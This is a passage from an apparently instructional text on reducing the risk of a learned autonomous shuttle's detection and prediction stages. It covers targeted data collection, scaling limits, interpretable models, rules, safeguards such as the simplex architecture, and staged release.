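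## How far does better data reduce the risk?

When a learned stage carries most of the risk, engineers often try to improve its training examples first. This doesn't require changing the pipeline's design, and models generally get more accurate with more data. How much the risk falls depends on which examples they add, how many they already have, and whether missing examples caused the failures.

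### Choosing what to collect

A team first groups the stage's failures by the conditions in which they happened and ranks the groups by harm. It then collects or labels examples for the worst group, retrains the stage and tests it on new cases.

The shuttle's detector misses only about ten people a year, too few to group. Its engineers could instead run it on a large store of recorded trips until they have 200 misses, then use fault injection to estimate how many of those the emergency brake would catch. All the figures in the table are invented.

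| Conditions | Misses | Caught by the brake | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, daytime | 90 | 98% | 1.8 |
| Night, open road | 50 | 96% | 2 |
| Night, stepping out from behind a parked vehicle | 40 | 60% | 16 |
| Everything else | 20 | 99% | 0.2 |

Rain causes the most detector misses, but people stepping out from behind parked vehicles at night account for 80 per cent of the misses that go uncaught. If the detector causes one collision a year, halving its misses in rain would prevent about one collision every 22 years, while halving its misses of people stepping out at night would prevent two every five years.

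Schmitt and colleagues warn that wrong priorities in data requests can lead to a biased model, and they advise engineers to set the priorities with people who know the domain. For the shuttle, those people could include the staff who ride along and know where people step out.

There is some evidence that choosing which examples to add works better than adding them at random. In a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, adding rare scenarios helped a driving model more than adding random ones (cited in Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*).

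The test cases have to be new encounters, because a detector may do well on a second image of a person it saw in training. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) went further and separated their data by region. They put two drives in the same split (training, validation or testing) if the drives passed through the same map area or were linked by a chain of overlapping drives. The shuttle's team should also retest the other groups, since retraining can make the detector worse in rain while it improves at night.

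### Finding rare examples

An operator may already have the images it needs in thousands of hours of recordings. Searching recordings for rare cases is called mining, and it requires a signal that something unusual happened. On the shuttle, one good signal is an emergency stop while the detector's list was empty. Another is a person who first appears on the list when already very close, because the detector probably missed them in earlier images.

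A hospital can similarly search its records for scans that a model classified as normal but where a biopsy later found a tumour. Those scans are worth reviewing. Like the brake, the biopsy is useful because its result does not depend on the model.

In active learning, the model helps to choose which unlabelled examples people should label next. Engineers train a first version, run it on the unlabelled images, send the most informative ones to human labellers, retrain, and repeat. A common measure of how informative an image might be is the entropy of the model's answer. If the model gives probability $p$ that a person is present, the entropy is

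$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It reaches its maximum of 1 when $p$ is 0.5, so the labellers first get the images about which the model is least sure.

This saves labelling time on easy images, but it can skip the most dangerous ones. If the detector gives a probability of 0.01 to the woman in the dark coat, the entropy is only 0.08 and her image is ranked near the bottom for labelling. Engineers can also select images on which several models disagree, but models trained on the same data share many errors. The brake's log can supply some of the confident misses that both methods overlook.

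Mined and actively selected images are harder than average by design. A team can use them to compare two versions of the detector on hard cases, but it needs an ordinary sample of encounters to estimate how often the detector fails in service.

### Correcting labels

Some of a team's existing examples may be mislabelled. To find them, the team can list the images where a trained model confidently disagrees with the label and have a second person check those images. It can also compare sensors, since a laser scan may show a person whom the labeller overlooked in a dark photograph.

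Wrong labels do the most damage when the labellers and the detector miss the same people. Suppose 1,000 people appear in the night test images and the detector misses 30 of them. If the labellers also missed 20 of those 30, the test records only 10 misses among 980 labelled people, or about 1 per cent, when the true rate is 3 per cent. After the team corrects the labels, the detector's score gets worse although the detector hasn't changed.

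Labels can also be wrong because of timing. Schmitt and colleagues point out that cameras, radar and laser sensors may record at slightly different moments. If the laser scan is a tenth of a second later than the image, a cyclist riding at 6 m/s will be 60 centimetres further along, and a box copied from the scan onto the image will be in the wrong place. Engineers can prevent this by time-stamping the data accurately.

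Correcting labels is not always worth the effort. Naumann and colleagues generated their labels for turns and lane changes automatically from maps. They checked the turn labels by calculating the angles in two ways and examining the cases where the two values differed. These cases were rare, often came from odd road layouts, and did not noticeably affect the results.

### Simulated and synthetic data

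Photographing people in front of a moving shuttle at night is too dangerous, but a simulator can produce the scene thousands of times, with exact labels and with different coats, vans and street lights. Engineers can also edit real images, for example by darkening them or adding a person.

The risk is that the detector learns a trait of simulated people that real people don't have, such as an unusually sharp outline. A team therefore has to measure the benefit on real images. It should also compare that benefit with what it would have gained by spending the same money on real recordings.

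Naumann and colleagues had a similar problem in reverse. They trained a driving model on real images and tested it in a simulator, where it did not improve as expected. They then altered the training images to look more like the simulator's, but performance plateaued as before. Either the difference in appearance was apparently not the main problem, or the alterations did not go far enough.

### Diminishing returns

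Error often falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples $n$. With an illustrative exponent of −0.3,

$$\text{error} \propto n^{-0.3}$$

Halving the error takes $2^{1/0.3} \approx 10$ times as much data, and halving it again takes 100 times the original amount. This is another reason to collect data for one group at a time. If the shuttle's training set has 500 encounters with people stepping out at night, and the same curve holds within that group, the team needs another 4,500 of them to halve the group's error. If the team collected at random, it would have to make the whole training set ten times larger to get them.

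Published results for driving can be much less favourable. Naumann and colleagues trained a model to predict a vehicle's path over the next three seconds directly from camera images. They used between 16 and 8,192 hours of training data and measured the error in the predicted position at three seconds. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced this error by 2.6 per cent, from 0.936 to 0.912 metres. An exponent of −0.3 would have meant a 19 per cent reduction.

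The reason is visible in the curve they fitted, which sets the largest error to 1:

$$E(n) = 0.543 + 1.358\,n^{-0.396}$$

Here $n$ is the number of hours. The exponent looks better than −0.3, but it applies only to the second term. The first term is a floor that data cannot lower. At 8,192 hours the floor already makes up about 93 per cent of the error, so by this curve even unlimited data would remove only the other 7 per cent. The researchers estimate the price of smaller gains:

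| Further reduction in error | Additional hours of driving |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 |
| 3% | about 29,000 |
| 5% | about 273,000 |

Even these estimates may be too low. When the researchers fitted the curve to data up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would achieve the error that actually took 8,192 hours.

The error floor depends partly on the model, however. A larger version reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data, 63 per cent less than the smaller one needed. A team whose results have levelled off should therefore try a larger model before paying for another year of recording, provided the vehicle's computer can run it fast enough.

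Average error can also hide larger errors in rarer manoeuvres. The vehicles were keeping to their lane in 91.8 per cent of the data, and the error there was 0.88 metres with the full training set. The error was 1.54 metres for lane changes and 1.73 metres for turns, and it fell more slowly for lane changes as data was added.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studied a stage closer to the shuttle's predictor. The researchers, at Waymo, trained 84 models on data from 447,000 hours of driving to forecast the movements of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The models' loss, a measure of how poorly they predicted the recorded movements, fell as a power of the computing used in training, with model size and data growing together, but it also levelled off towards a minimum. The researchers could not tell whether this was because they were near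 the limit of how predictable people are, because examples were repeated or overlapped, or because the perception stage had failed to pass on some information.

In their fits, the best number of examples rose as computing to the power 0.44 and the best model size as computing to the power 0.63. Ten times as many examples would therefore go with roughly 190 times the computing and a model about 27 times as large. The rate of improvement also differed between vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so a team can't use a curve for vehicles to plan how much pedestrian data to collect.

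### When added data did not help

A lower prediction error is useful only if the vehicle drives better. Naumann and colleagues tested this on two simulated motorway routes with little traffic, measuring how far the vehicle went before it left the road. The distance increased with up to 256 hours of training data, then stayed at about one kilometre. With up to 32 times as much data, the models kept predicting recorded paths more accurately but drove no further. Using larger models did not increase the distance either.

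The researchers attribute this partly to the model having learned by imitating recorded drivers, who were nearly always in the middle of their lane. When the simulated vehicle drifted towards the edge, it was in a position that the recordings seldom contained, and another thousand hours of good driving would add few examples of it. The researchers suggest adding examples of steering back from near the edge, but they did not test this.

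Jeon and colleagues found a plateau even earlier. They trained a model to imitate human driving from nine-second scenes in Waymo's public data, and its results in simulation levelled off after about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours. To see what the model had learned, they used probes, simple classifiers that predict another vehicle's position one to four seconds ahead from the model's internal values. The probes' score peaked at about 10,000 scenes, then fell slightly with more data before levelling off.

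Most of the public data is uneventful, and the model's predictions improved most for easy cases such as vehicles going straight. In near-collisions, the models still registered the dangerous vehicle too late. They also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles from the scene, which should have made driving easier. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly learned to rely on vehicles that were irrelevant to the right decision.

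In Waymo's simulations, failures kept falling as the models and their training grew. Baniodeh and colleagues counted a 30-second scenario as failed if the vehicle caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Because the count combines collisions with differences in progress, it can't show how much safer the larger models were.

Waymo's models received the positions of other road users from a perception stage and chose among 128 plans, while NVIDIA's produced a single path from camera images. The shuttle's team can't assume that either result applies to its own detector. Before buying more data, the team can train the detector on a quarter, a half and all of its present data, test each version with the planner and brake, and see whether driving is still improving as the data grows.

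### What data requirements should specify

A useful data requirement starts from something the shuttle must do safely and states what data would support it. A request for "more night images" could bring in 10,000 pictures of an empty street. The figures here are invented.

| A requirement should state | Example for the shuttle's detector |
|---|---|
| The safety requirement it supports | The shuttle must detect wheelchair users in time to stop |
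| Conditions and amounts | 3,000 encounters by day and 3,000 at night, a third of each in rain |
| What counts as one case | One person passing the shuttle, however many images show them |
| Labelling rules | Box anyone who is at least a quarter visible; two people label every night image |
| Separation | No street appears in both the training and the test data |
| When the data expire | Collect again if the route, the camera or the kind of traffic changes |

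ISO/PAS 8800, the standard for AI in road vehicles, sets out a life cycle for datasets that runs from requirements and design to maintenance. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, a team must be able to follow its links between safety requirements and data requirements in both directions. The team can then look up which data should have prevented the detector from failing a test with wheelchair users, or which safety claims depended on a faulty batch of images.

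Abbaspour and colleagues give numerical limits for a stage that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. The stage must be right at least 99 per cent of the time by day and night, with at most one false classification in ten hours. Its accuracy may differ by no more than 2 per cent between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads. The last limit is especially useful because a good average can't make up for poor results on wet rural roads.

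The example also shows why a requirement has to define what counts as one case. The stage must give a confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each score counted as a classification, 99 per cent accuracy would permit 1,800 errors in that time rather than one.

### Checking coverage

To check coverage, a team can make a grid of the shuttle's operating conditions and count the separate encounters in each cell. It then compares each count with how often the shuttle meets those conditions in service and how much harm a failure there would do.

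Even a large dataset can have very little data for some combinations of conditions. In the data that Naumann and colleagues used, 4 per cent of driving was on rural roads, 9 per cent at night and 5 per cent on snow or ice. If these conditions were independent, 8,192 hours would include only about an hour and a half of rural driving at night on snow or ice. Doubling the dataset would add another hour and a half, while one well-chosen winter trip could add more.

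A grid of every combination of conditions soon becomes too large to manage. Four road types, three levels of light and three road surfaces make 36 cells, and adding five kinds of pedestrian and three speeds makes 540. A team can require examples of every pair of conditions, and fill complete combinations only where a failure would be most harmful. Having examples in a cell doesn't prove that the stage has learned from them, so the team also has to test each important group.

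### What more data does not repair

Better data cannot correct a stage that optimizes the wrong objective, or a later stage that responds wrongly to a correct output. According to NHTSA, the vehicles in Waymo's flooded-road recall had already detected the water, so more images of floods would not have helped.

The school-bus recall is harder to judge. Waymo told NHTSA that waiting vehicles set off again to get out of the way. Koopman disputes this in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, because in many of the videos the vehicles never visibly stopped or slowed. He also quotes Waymo as saying it had collected data on bus lights with the school district in Austin, Texas. Such data could help if the vehicles failed to recognise the lights, but not if they recognised them and gave priority to something else.

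The NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in which the vehicle did stop, then prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. A model trained to imitate every driver on that street would have had five bad examples to copy, and more recordings of the same kind would not teach it that the law requires drivers to stop.

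According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA began reviewing the recall in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed its software remedy. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Neither fact shows whether the added data helped, because Waymo has not published the effect of each change.

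The sensors also limit how far better data can reduce the risk. More training images won't let the shuttle's camera see through a parked van. Adding cameras with different views can help somewhat. When Naumann and colleagues added two side cameras to the front one, errors in turns and lane changes fell by 4 to 5 per cent, while errors in lane keeping hardly changed.

Streets also change after release. If a company starts renting out electric scooters along the route, the detector's images of pedestrians and cyclists may no longer be enough, and the operator has to collect new ones. Some data can practically be given an expiry date. Abbaspour and colleagues would bar a car from full autonomous driving if it had not updated its map within 24 hours, unless it could confirm from a stored map that it was in a permitted area.

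The hardest gaps to fill are the cases nobody thought to collect. If the grid has no row for people lying in the road, the team can fill every cell without ever training the detector on such a case. The team may find some of these missing cases in the brake's log.

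## When is it safer to simplify a stage, replace it with rules or add a safeguard?

When better data stops reducing a stage's risk, the shuttle's engineers could change the design by using a simpler model, replacing the learned stage with written rules, adding a safeguard, or merging several stages into one network. Each change removes some failures but may move the risk to another part of the shuttle.

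### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that whenever a wrong decision could seriously hurt someone, engineers should build an interpretable model from the start, meaning one where people can follow how it reaches its output. Engineers often instead train a second model to explain the outputs of a black box, a model people can't follow because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret.

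Rudin's main objection is that explanations of a black box cannot be completely faithful. An explanation that matched the black box on every input would make the black box unnecessary. One that matches it 90 per cent of the time is wrong for the other 10 per cent, and users don't know which cases those are. Explanations can also leave out too much. She shows two maps of the regions a network relied on in a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

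Complicated models also create more chances for data-entry errors. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them at random, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error ($1 - 0.99^{130}$). The CORELS algorithm produced a three-rule model, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county.

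CORELS looks for the list of rules $f$ that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases } f \text{ gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, and Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take much more computing and expert time than black boxes.

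Rudin expects accurate interpretable models to exist for many tasks because many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well. If that set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. The same fact worried D'Amour and colleagues, whose 50 image classifiers had nearly equal test scores but behaved differently elsewhere. They saw a danger in leaving the choice among such models to chance. Rudin thinks engineers can use that choice to pick a model they can check. Her argument makes a simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one, so a team has to look for it.

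### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data, such as a table whose columns have a clear meaning. The shuttle's motion predictor works on data like this, since it receives people's positions and movements. Its engineers could try an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up one learned curve $f_j$ for each input $x_j$ and a few terms for pairs of inputs:

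$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j,k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

If the score measured how likely someone was to step into the road, an engineer could plot the curve for distance from the kerb. The curve might show people at the kerb as the least likely to step out, perhaps because most of them in the training data were waiting for a bus. The engineer could then correct the curve before release.

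In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compared how well an EBM and nine other models identified people who had already had a heart attack, using health-survey answers from 442,067 people. Each model's score was the probability that it ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who has not. The EBM scored 0.843, the best black box 0.844 and plain logistic regression 0.841. Two inputs that people usually acquire only after a diagnosis, such as a chest scan, had raised every model's score by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models.

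The survey is only one dataset, and readable models do less well in broader comparisons. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard of TabArena, a benchmark with 51 datasets that uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means the higher-rated model should win about 91 per cent of comparisons (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). The last column applies the same formula to smaller and larger gaps.

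| Method | Elo rating | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 18% |
| EBM | 1,254 | — |
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 1,411 | 71% |
| Kumo-Tabular (a large pretrained network) | 1,957 | 98% |

Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins, not by how much. The leaderboard also measures margins. On average, the best method for each dataset had 21 per cent less error than the EBM and 17 per cent less than LightGBM, so the gap between those two was smaller than it looks from their ratings. But on the 13 datasets where the models predicted a number, LightGBM should beat the EBM 89 per cent of the time. A motion predictor also predicts numbers, so the shuttle's team can't assume that an EBM would match its current model.

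The gap depends heavily on the dataset. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.701 on one dataset, while XGBoost, a black box, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.476 against XGBoost's 0.942, although a decision tree, which people can also read, reached 0.844. There is also no single interpretable method to try first. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting numbers, but there was no stable ranking for classification.

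*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, makes her earlier claim more precise. It accepts that very small models almost always lose some accuracy but finds no evidence that interpretable models in general lose accuracy. The leaderboard results are now evidence against the broader claim for EBMs, although some other interpretable model might do better. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, making it more complex in steps and measuring the gain from each step. This advice works whether or not interpretable models generally lose accuracy.

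### What a team gains by reading the model

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also tested whether being able to read a model helps with repairing it. With a single threshold for everyone, their EBM detected 75.4 per cent of women's past heart attacks and 89.0 per cent of men's. The researchers could see in the model that sex affected the result partly in combination with age, general health and smoking. Editing those parts of the model and adjusting its baseline for each sex reduced the gap, averaged over five runs, from 12.8 percentage points to 1.0.

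Reading the model helped the researchers find out why the gap existed, but they did not need to read it to reduce the gap. Separate thresholds for men and women reduced it to 1.3 points in the EBM and 1.1 in XGBoost. A team should therefore ask which failures its engineers would find by reading the model but not by testing it.

For the shuttle, switching to an EBM is safer only if it lowers the risk calculated by the formula. The present predictor makes 50 errors a year, of which 0.5 per cent get past the planner, causing 0.25 collisions. An EBM might make 60 errors a year but let engineers see where it is weak and widen the planner's margins there. If that cuts the share of errors that get past the planner to 0.3 per cent, collisions fall to 0.18 a year. If the engineers learn nothing useful from the EBM's curves, the share stays at 0.5 per cent and collisions rise to 0.30. All these figures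 are invented. Wider margins also make the shuttle brake more, which moves some of the risk from pedestrians to standing passengers.

### Images are harder

The detector works on pixels, and a short list of important pixels would not show what a pedestrian looks like. Rudin agrees and describes a different kind of interpretable network. It learns typical parts of each class, such as the head of a particular bird, and classifies a new image by how closely parts of the image resemble them, so these similarities explain how it actually reached its decision. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on but harder to train.

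*Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020) replies to Rudin that interpretable models are clearly preferable for simple structured data, but that some of the most important medical uses of machine learning depend on black boxes that process complex data such as scans. Results on bird classification don't show that an interpretable model would work as well on street scenes. Even a detector that did would show which parts of an image made it report a person, but the shuttle's most dangerous failure is missing one. It might help engineers investigate a miss afterwards, but it would not warn the planner.

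### Replacing a stage with rules

Engineers can write rules for predicting how a pedestrian might move, though not for recognising one. The simplest rule is for the planner to treat as occupied every place a person could reach before the shuttle stops. At 5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the shuttle needs about 1.55 seconds to stop. Somebody walking briskly at 2 m/s covers 3.1 metres in that time, so the shuttle would have to slow down for anyone within about three metres of its path.

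This rule prevents collisions caused by wrong forecasts, as long as nobody moves faster than the assumed top speed. It would not protect people the detector misses, who account for 80 per cent of the shuttle's risk. On a street with narrow pavements, the shuttle would constantly have to crawl or stop. The rule is a good replacement where people are usually far from the shuttle's path, but elsewhere it mostly replaces collisions with delays and sudden braking.

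Rules can also limit a learned stage instead of replacing it. *Planning for Mistakes* recommends restricting a model's output to a fixed range, or overriding it for inputs on which it is known to fail. For example, the shuttle could reject a forecast that a pedestrian will move at 15 m/s. This rule would catch impossible forecasts but not plausible ones that turn out to be wrong, such as a forecast that someone will wait at the kerb.

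### Narrowing the conditions

A team can also make the shuttle's job easy enough for rules to suffice. For a speed $v$, a reaction time $t$ and a deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With the same reaction time and braking as before, the shuttle needs 4.6 metres to stop from 5 m/s but only 1.5 metres from 2.5 m/s. If the emergency brake's sensor reliably picks up solid objects up to three metres ahead (an invented range), halving the speed lets the brake stop the shuttle before it reaches anything standing in its path, even if the detector misses it. The detector is then needed mainly for a smooth ride. The shuttle could still hit someone who steps out a metre ahead, but at a lower speed.

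A speed limit is easy to enforce because a wheel sensor can measure speed. Other restrictions, such as avoiding fog, may need a learned stage to recognise the conditions. The National Academies suggest training it on examples from just outside the permitted conditions, then setting its threshold so that it recognises nearly every departure from them. A stricter threshold also takes the shuttle out of service more often when nothing is wrong.

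Narrowing the operating conditions therefore lowers the risk most when a simple sensor, a clock or a fence can enforce the limit. London's Docklands Light Railway has run driverless trains since 1987, and trains like these usually run on their own fenced-off track. On a public street, drivers may overtake dangerously if a shuttle is limited to low speeds. If the shuttle stops running at night, its passengers may walk home along the same road in the dark. The shuttle's own collision figures would include neither effect, so the operator should look for them separately.

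### Input checks and detectors of the unfamiliar

A safeguard leaves the learned stage unchanged and is meant to stop its failures from causing harm. The simplest kind checks the input. A few lines of code can detect a camera image that is very dark, blurred or low in contrast, and the shuttle can then slow down or rely on another sensor. This check would flag an image of an unlit street, but not one of a woman in a dark coat on a well-lit street, because that image as a whole would look normal.

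The National Academies want every learned stage to have its own novelty detector for inputs unlike its training data. Testing one is awkward because engineers usually want to train on any images they collect of an unfamiliar object, which makes the object familiar. They have to hold some back for the test. A learned monitor can also be attacked deliberately. On RobustBench, a test that uses images altered to fool classifiers, the best accuracy is not much above 70 per cent.

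False alarms can make even a good monitor hard to use. The perception monitor of Antonante and colleagues missed 8 per cent of simulated collisions and raised false alarms in 7 per cent of the other scenarios. Nearly a quarter of all the scenarios ended in a collision, whereas the shuttle's detector misses only ten people in 10,000 encounters. With the same error rates on the shuttle, the monitor would flag about nine of the ten misses each year and raise about 660 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 70 would be real.

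The heart-attack model had a milder version of the same problem. It missed 15 per cent of the respondents who had had a heart attack and wrongly flagged 32 per cent of those who had not. Because fewer than 6 per cent of respondents had had a heart attack, only about one in seven of the people flagged had actually had one.

The shuttle therefore needs a response that is safe enough to make hundreds of times a year. Emergency braking on every alarm would injure passengers. When a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that it slow down, turn up the headlights and look again from closer up. These gentler measures work only if the alarm comes early. If somebody steps out from behind a van, the shuttle has time for only one response, which must be to brake.

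### Abstaining and handing over to a person

A learned stage can also abstain, which means giving no answer when it is unsure. In conformal prediction, the model gives a set of possible answers $C(X)$ for an input $X$. Engineers use held-back examples to make the set just large enough to include the correct answer $Y$ with a chosen probability:

$$\Pr\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the set should include the correct answer at least 90 per cent of the time. If the set contains both "will step out" and "will wait", the predictor has in effect abstained, and the planner should prepare for both.

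The guarantee holds only on average across all cases. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 for their survey, the sets included the correct answer for only 86 per cent of men and 82 per cent of people over 60. Calibrating each group separately corrected this. The shuttle's engineers could likewise calibrate the predictor separately for day and night. This wouldn't work for people missing from the detector's list, because the predictor has no input for them.

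Handing over to a remote worker is suitable for a shuttle stuck behind a delivery van, but it takes too long to replace the emergency brake. The worker might easily need ten seconds to understand the scene, and a shuttle travelling at 5 m/s covers 50 metres in that time. The shuttle therefore has to stop before the worker decides how it should continue. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a train that asks a remote operator for help if an obstacle has not moved after 20 seconds. It also warns that people who receive too many prompts start dismissing them without looking. A person can be wrong even when paying attention, as when a Waymo remote worker answered that a stopped school bus had no active signals.

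### The simplex architecture

Some safeguards can take control of the system. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the simplex architecture, which has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch that selects which one is in control.

The switch depends on a recovery region $R$, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. Suppose the system is in state $x$, the complex controller proposes command $u$, and $F(x,u)$ is the state that would follow. The switch applies this rule many times a second:

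$$\text{use } u \text{ if } F(x,u) \in R, \text{ otherwise switch to the simple controller}$$

If the system starts inside $R$, it stays there whatever the complex controller proposes. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777's sophisticated main flight controller had to keep the aircraft within limits where a simpler controller, based on the older 747's, could keep it stable.

On the shuttle, the simple controller could be full braking, and $R$ could be all the states where the nearest obstacle is farther away than the stopping distance. The team could then install a learned planner without having to prove that it never accelerates towards someone. The shuttle will lose some performance, since the switch will sometimes reject commands that would have turned out well.

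The guarantee depends on the switch having the correct state. If the switch gets the distance to the nearest obstacle from the detector, and the detector misses a person, the switch will allow a command that hits her. The simplex architecture is a strong protection against bad planning or control, but it protects against bad perception only if the switch can measure distance without the detector. That separate measurement is harder to verify than a braking rule, because a sensor may miss dark clothing or mistake a plastic bag for an obstacle.

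A related change that takes very little work is to make the safe action the default. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of train doors that can close on a passenger when the software reading the door sensor crashes. The designers should make the doors stay open unless the software confirms that the doorway is clear. Similarly, the shuttle should stop if the detector's list doesn't arrive, instead of assuming that the road is empty.

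### Backups that fail together

Another option is to install several detectors and combine their answers. The table uses invented figures and assumes that the detectors' errors are independent.

| When the shuttle brakes | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A single detector reports a person | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Any one of three detectors reports a person | 1 in a billion | 3 in 100 |
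| At least two of three detectors report a person | 3 in a million | 3 in 10,000 |

Real detectors trained on the same images will fall far short of these figures because they will make many of the same errors.

*Planning for Mistakes* recommends combining different kinds of sensors, such as cameras, radar, laser scanners and thermal cameras. That protects the shuttle from glare, which blinds a camera but not radar, but it won't help when a parked van blocks every sensor's view. Training can also cause detectors that use different sensors to make the same mistakes. If labellers mark people in the laser scans and engineers copy the boxes onto the camera images, anyone the labellers miss will be unlabelled in both sets, and both detectors may learn to ignore similar people.

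Before adding a second detector, a team should therefore test it on the cases the first one missed. A detector that finds 90 per cent of them is a useful backup, but one that finds 20 per cent leaves most of the risk in place and gives the vehicle another source of false alarms and less spare computing power.

### Merging the stages into one network

An end-to-end network takes in sensor data and produces a path or driving commands, without separate detection, prediction and planning stages. Its supporters argue that useful information is lost between separate stages. The shuttle's detector passes on a list of positions, but the image may also show that a man is looking at his phone, or that a ball has just rolled out between two cars. The detector also drops objects below its confidence threshold, although a 30 per cent chance of a child might be reason to slow down. A network trained as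 a whole can learn to keep whatever information helps it drive.

Some recent results fit this argument. When the performance of Waymo's motion-forecasting models levelled off, Baniodeh and colleagues (2025) could not rule out that the perception stage had failed to pass on information the models needed. Liao and colleagues (2026) trained detection and planning together with a safety weighting, and collisions on recorded drives fell even though the standard detection score dropped slightly. An interface also contributed to the harm in Tempe, where Uber's system discarded the woman's tracking history each time it reclassified her, but Uber repaired that interface without merging the stages.

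Merging stages leaves engineers with fewer places to inspect the system and intervene. If the merged network doesn't produce a list of people, they can't substitute a correct list to see whether detection was at fault, or delete a person from it to measure the catch rate. They also can't apply a written rule about how much room to leave each person unless they add another detector. Retraining the merged network to fix one problem can change everything it does, whereas a team with separate stages can often fix a problem without changing the planner's rules.

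Failures in learned driving models can be hard to diagnose. Naumann and colleagues' simulated vehicle kept leaving the road, but they had no separate planner to test for the cause. Jeon and colleagues had to train probes to discover that their model registered dangerous vehicles too late. Neither study shows whether a chain of separate stages would have driven better.

A team can train the stages together and still keep the list of people as an output that engineers can check and the planner's rules can use. Some information may bypass the list inside the network, so a correct list doesn't prove that the network used it. Engineers can test this by deleting a person from the list and seeing whether the planned path changes.

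Merging is most likely to lower the risk when investigations repeatedly trace failures to information lost between stages, and the team has enough data on rare situations to train and test the whole network. If most failures come from people the camera barely shows, merging only moves those failures into a larger network, where they are harder to find. In either case, the emergency brake should stay outside the network and keep its own sensor. After a merge, the planner's written rules would no longer limit what the shuttle does, so the brake would have to catch bad paths as well as missed people.

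## How is a changed stage tested and released in steps?

Suppose the shuttle's engineers have retrained the detector on more images of people stepping out from behind parked vehicles at night. Retraining can make a network worse at cases it used to handle, and the predictor and planner have so far run only on the old detector's lists. The team therefore releases the new detector in steps.

| Step | What the team does | What it can reveal | What it misses |
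|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Runs the detector alone on labelled images kept out of training | Misses and false alarms in each group of conditions | How later stages respond to the new lists |
| Replay | Feeds recorded sensor data through the whole system | Stages that no longer work well together | What would have happened if the shuttle had driven differently |
| Simulation | Lets the whole system drive in an artificial street | Results of the shuttle's own actions, even in dangerous scenes | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
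| Shadow running | Runs the new detector on live images and records its lists, while the old detector drives | Problems with live data, timing and computing load | Results of acting on the new lists |
| Supervised trial | Lets the new detector drive, with a trained person ready to stop the shuttle | Results of its actions on a real street | Rare failures |
| Limited release | Puts it on a few shuttles, with limits on place and time | How it performs without a supervisor | Rarer failures, and conditions outside the limits |
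| Wider release | Puts it on every shuttle, monitors them and keeps the old version ready | Failures too rare to appear earlier | Failures that nobody records |

In the first four steps, a bad detector only wastes the team's time. From the supervised trial onwards, it can cause the vehicle to hit someone. A supervisor protects people only while paying attention, as the Tempe crash showed.

### Why recordings miss the effects of the system's own actions

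A replay can't show how a new detector would change what happens next. If the new detector found a cyclist one second earlier than the old one did, the shuttle in service would slow down, the cyclist might pull out in front of it, and the camera would see the street from further back. In a replay, the images still come from where the old version drove, and the cyclist does what she did that day. Shadow running has the same limitation because the old detector is still in control.

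Small errors can also grow once a vehicle drifts into positions that its training recordings seldom contain. *LaWanle* (2026) describes this problem in systems that learn by imitating human drivers. Tests on recordings don't show it, because each new image comes from the recorded driver's position, not from where the system's errors would have taken the vehicle.

Shadow running can give a fair count of a detector's misses, because the camera image at a given instant hardly depends on the detector's output at that instant. It is a much weaker test of a planner, whose output decides where the vehicle goes next.

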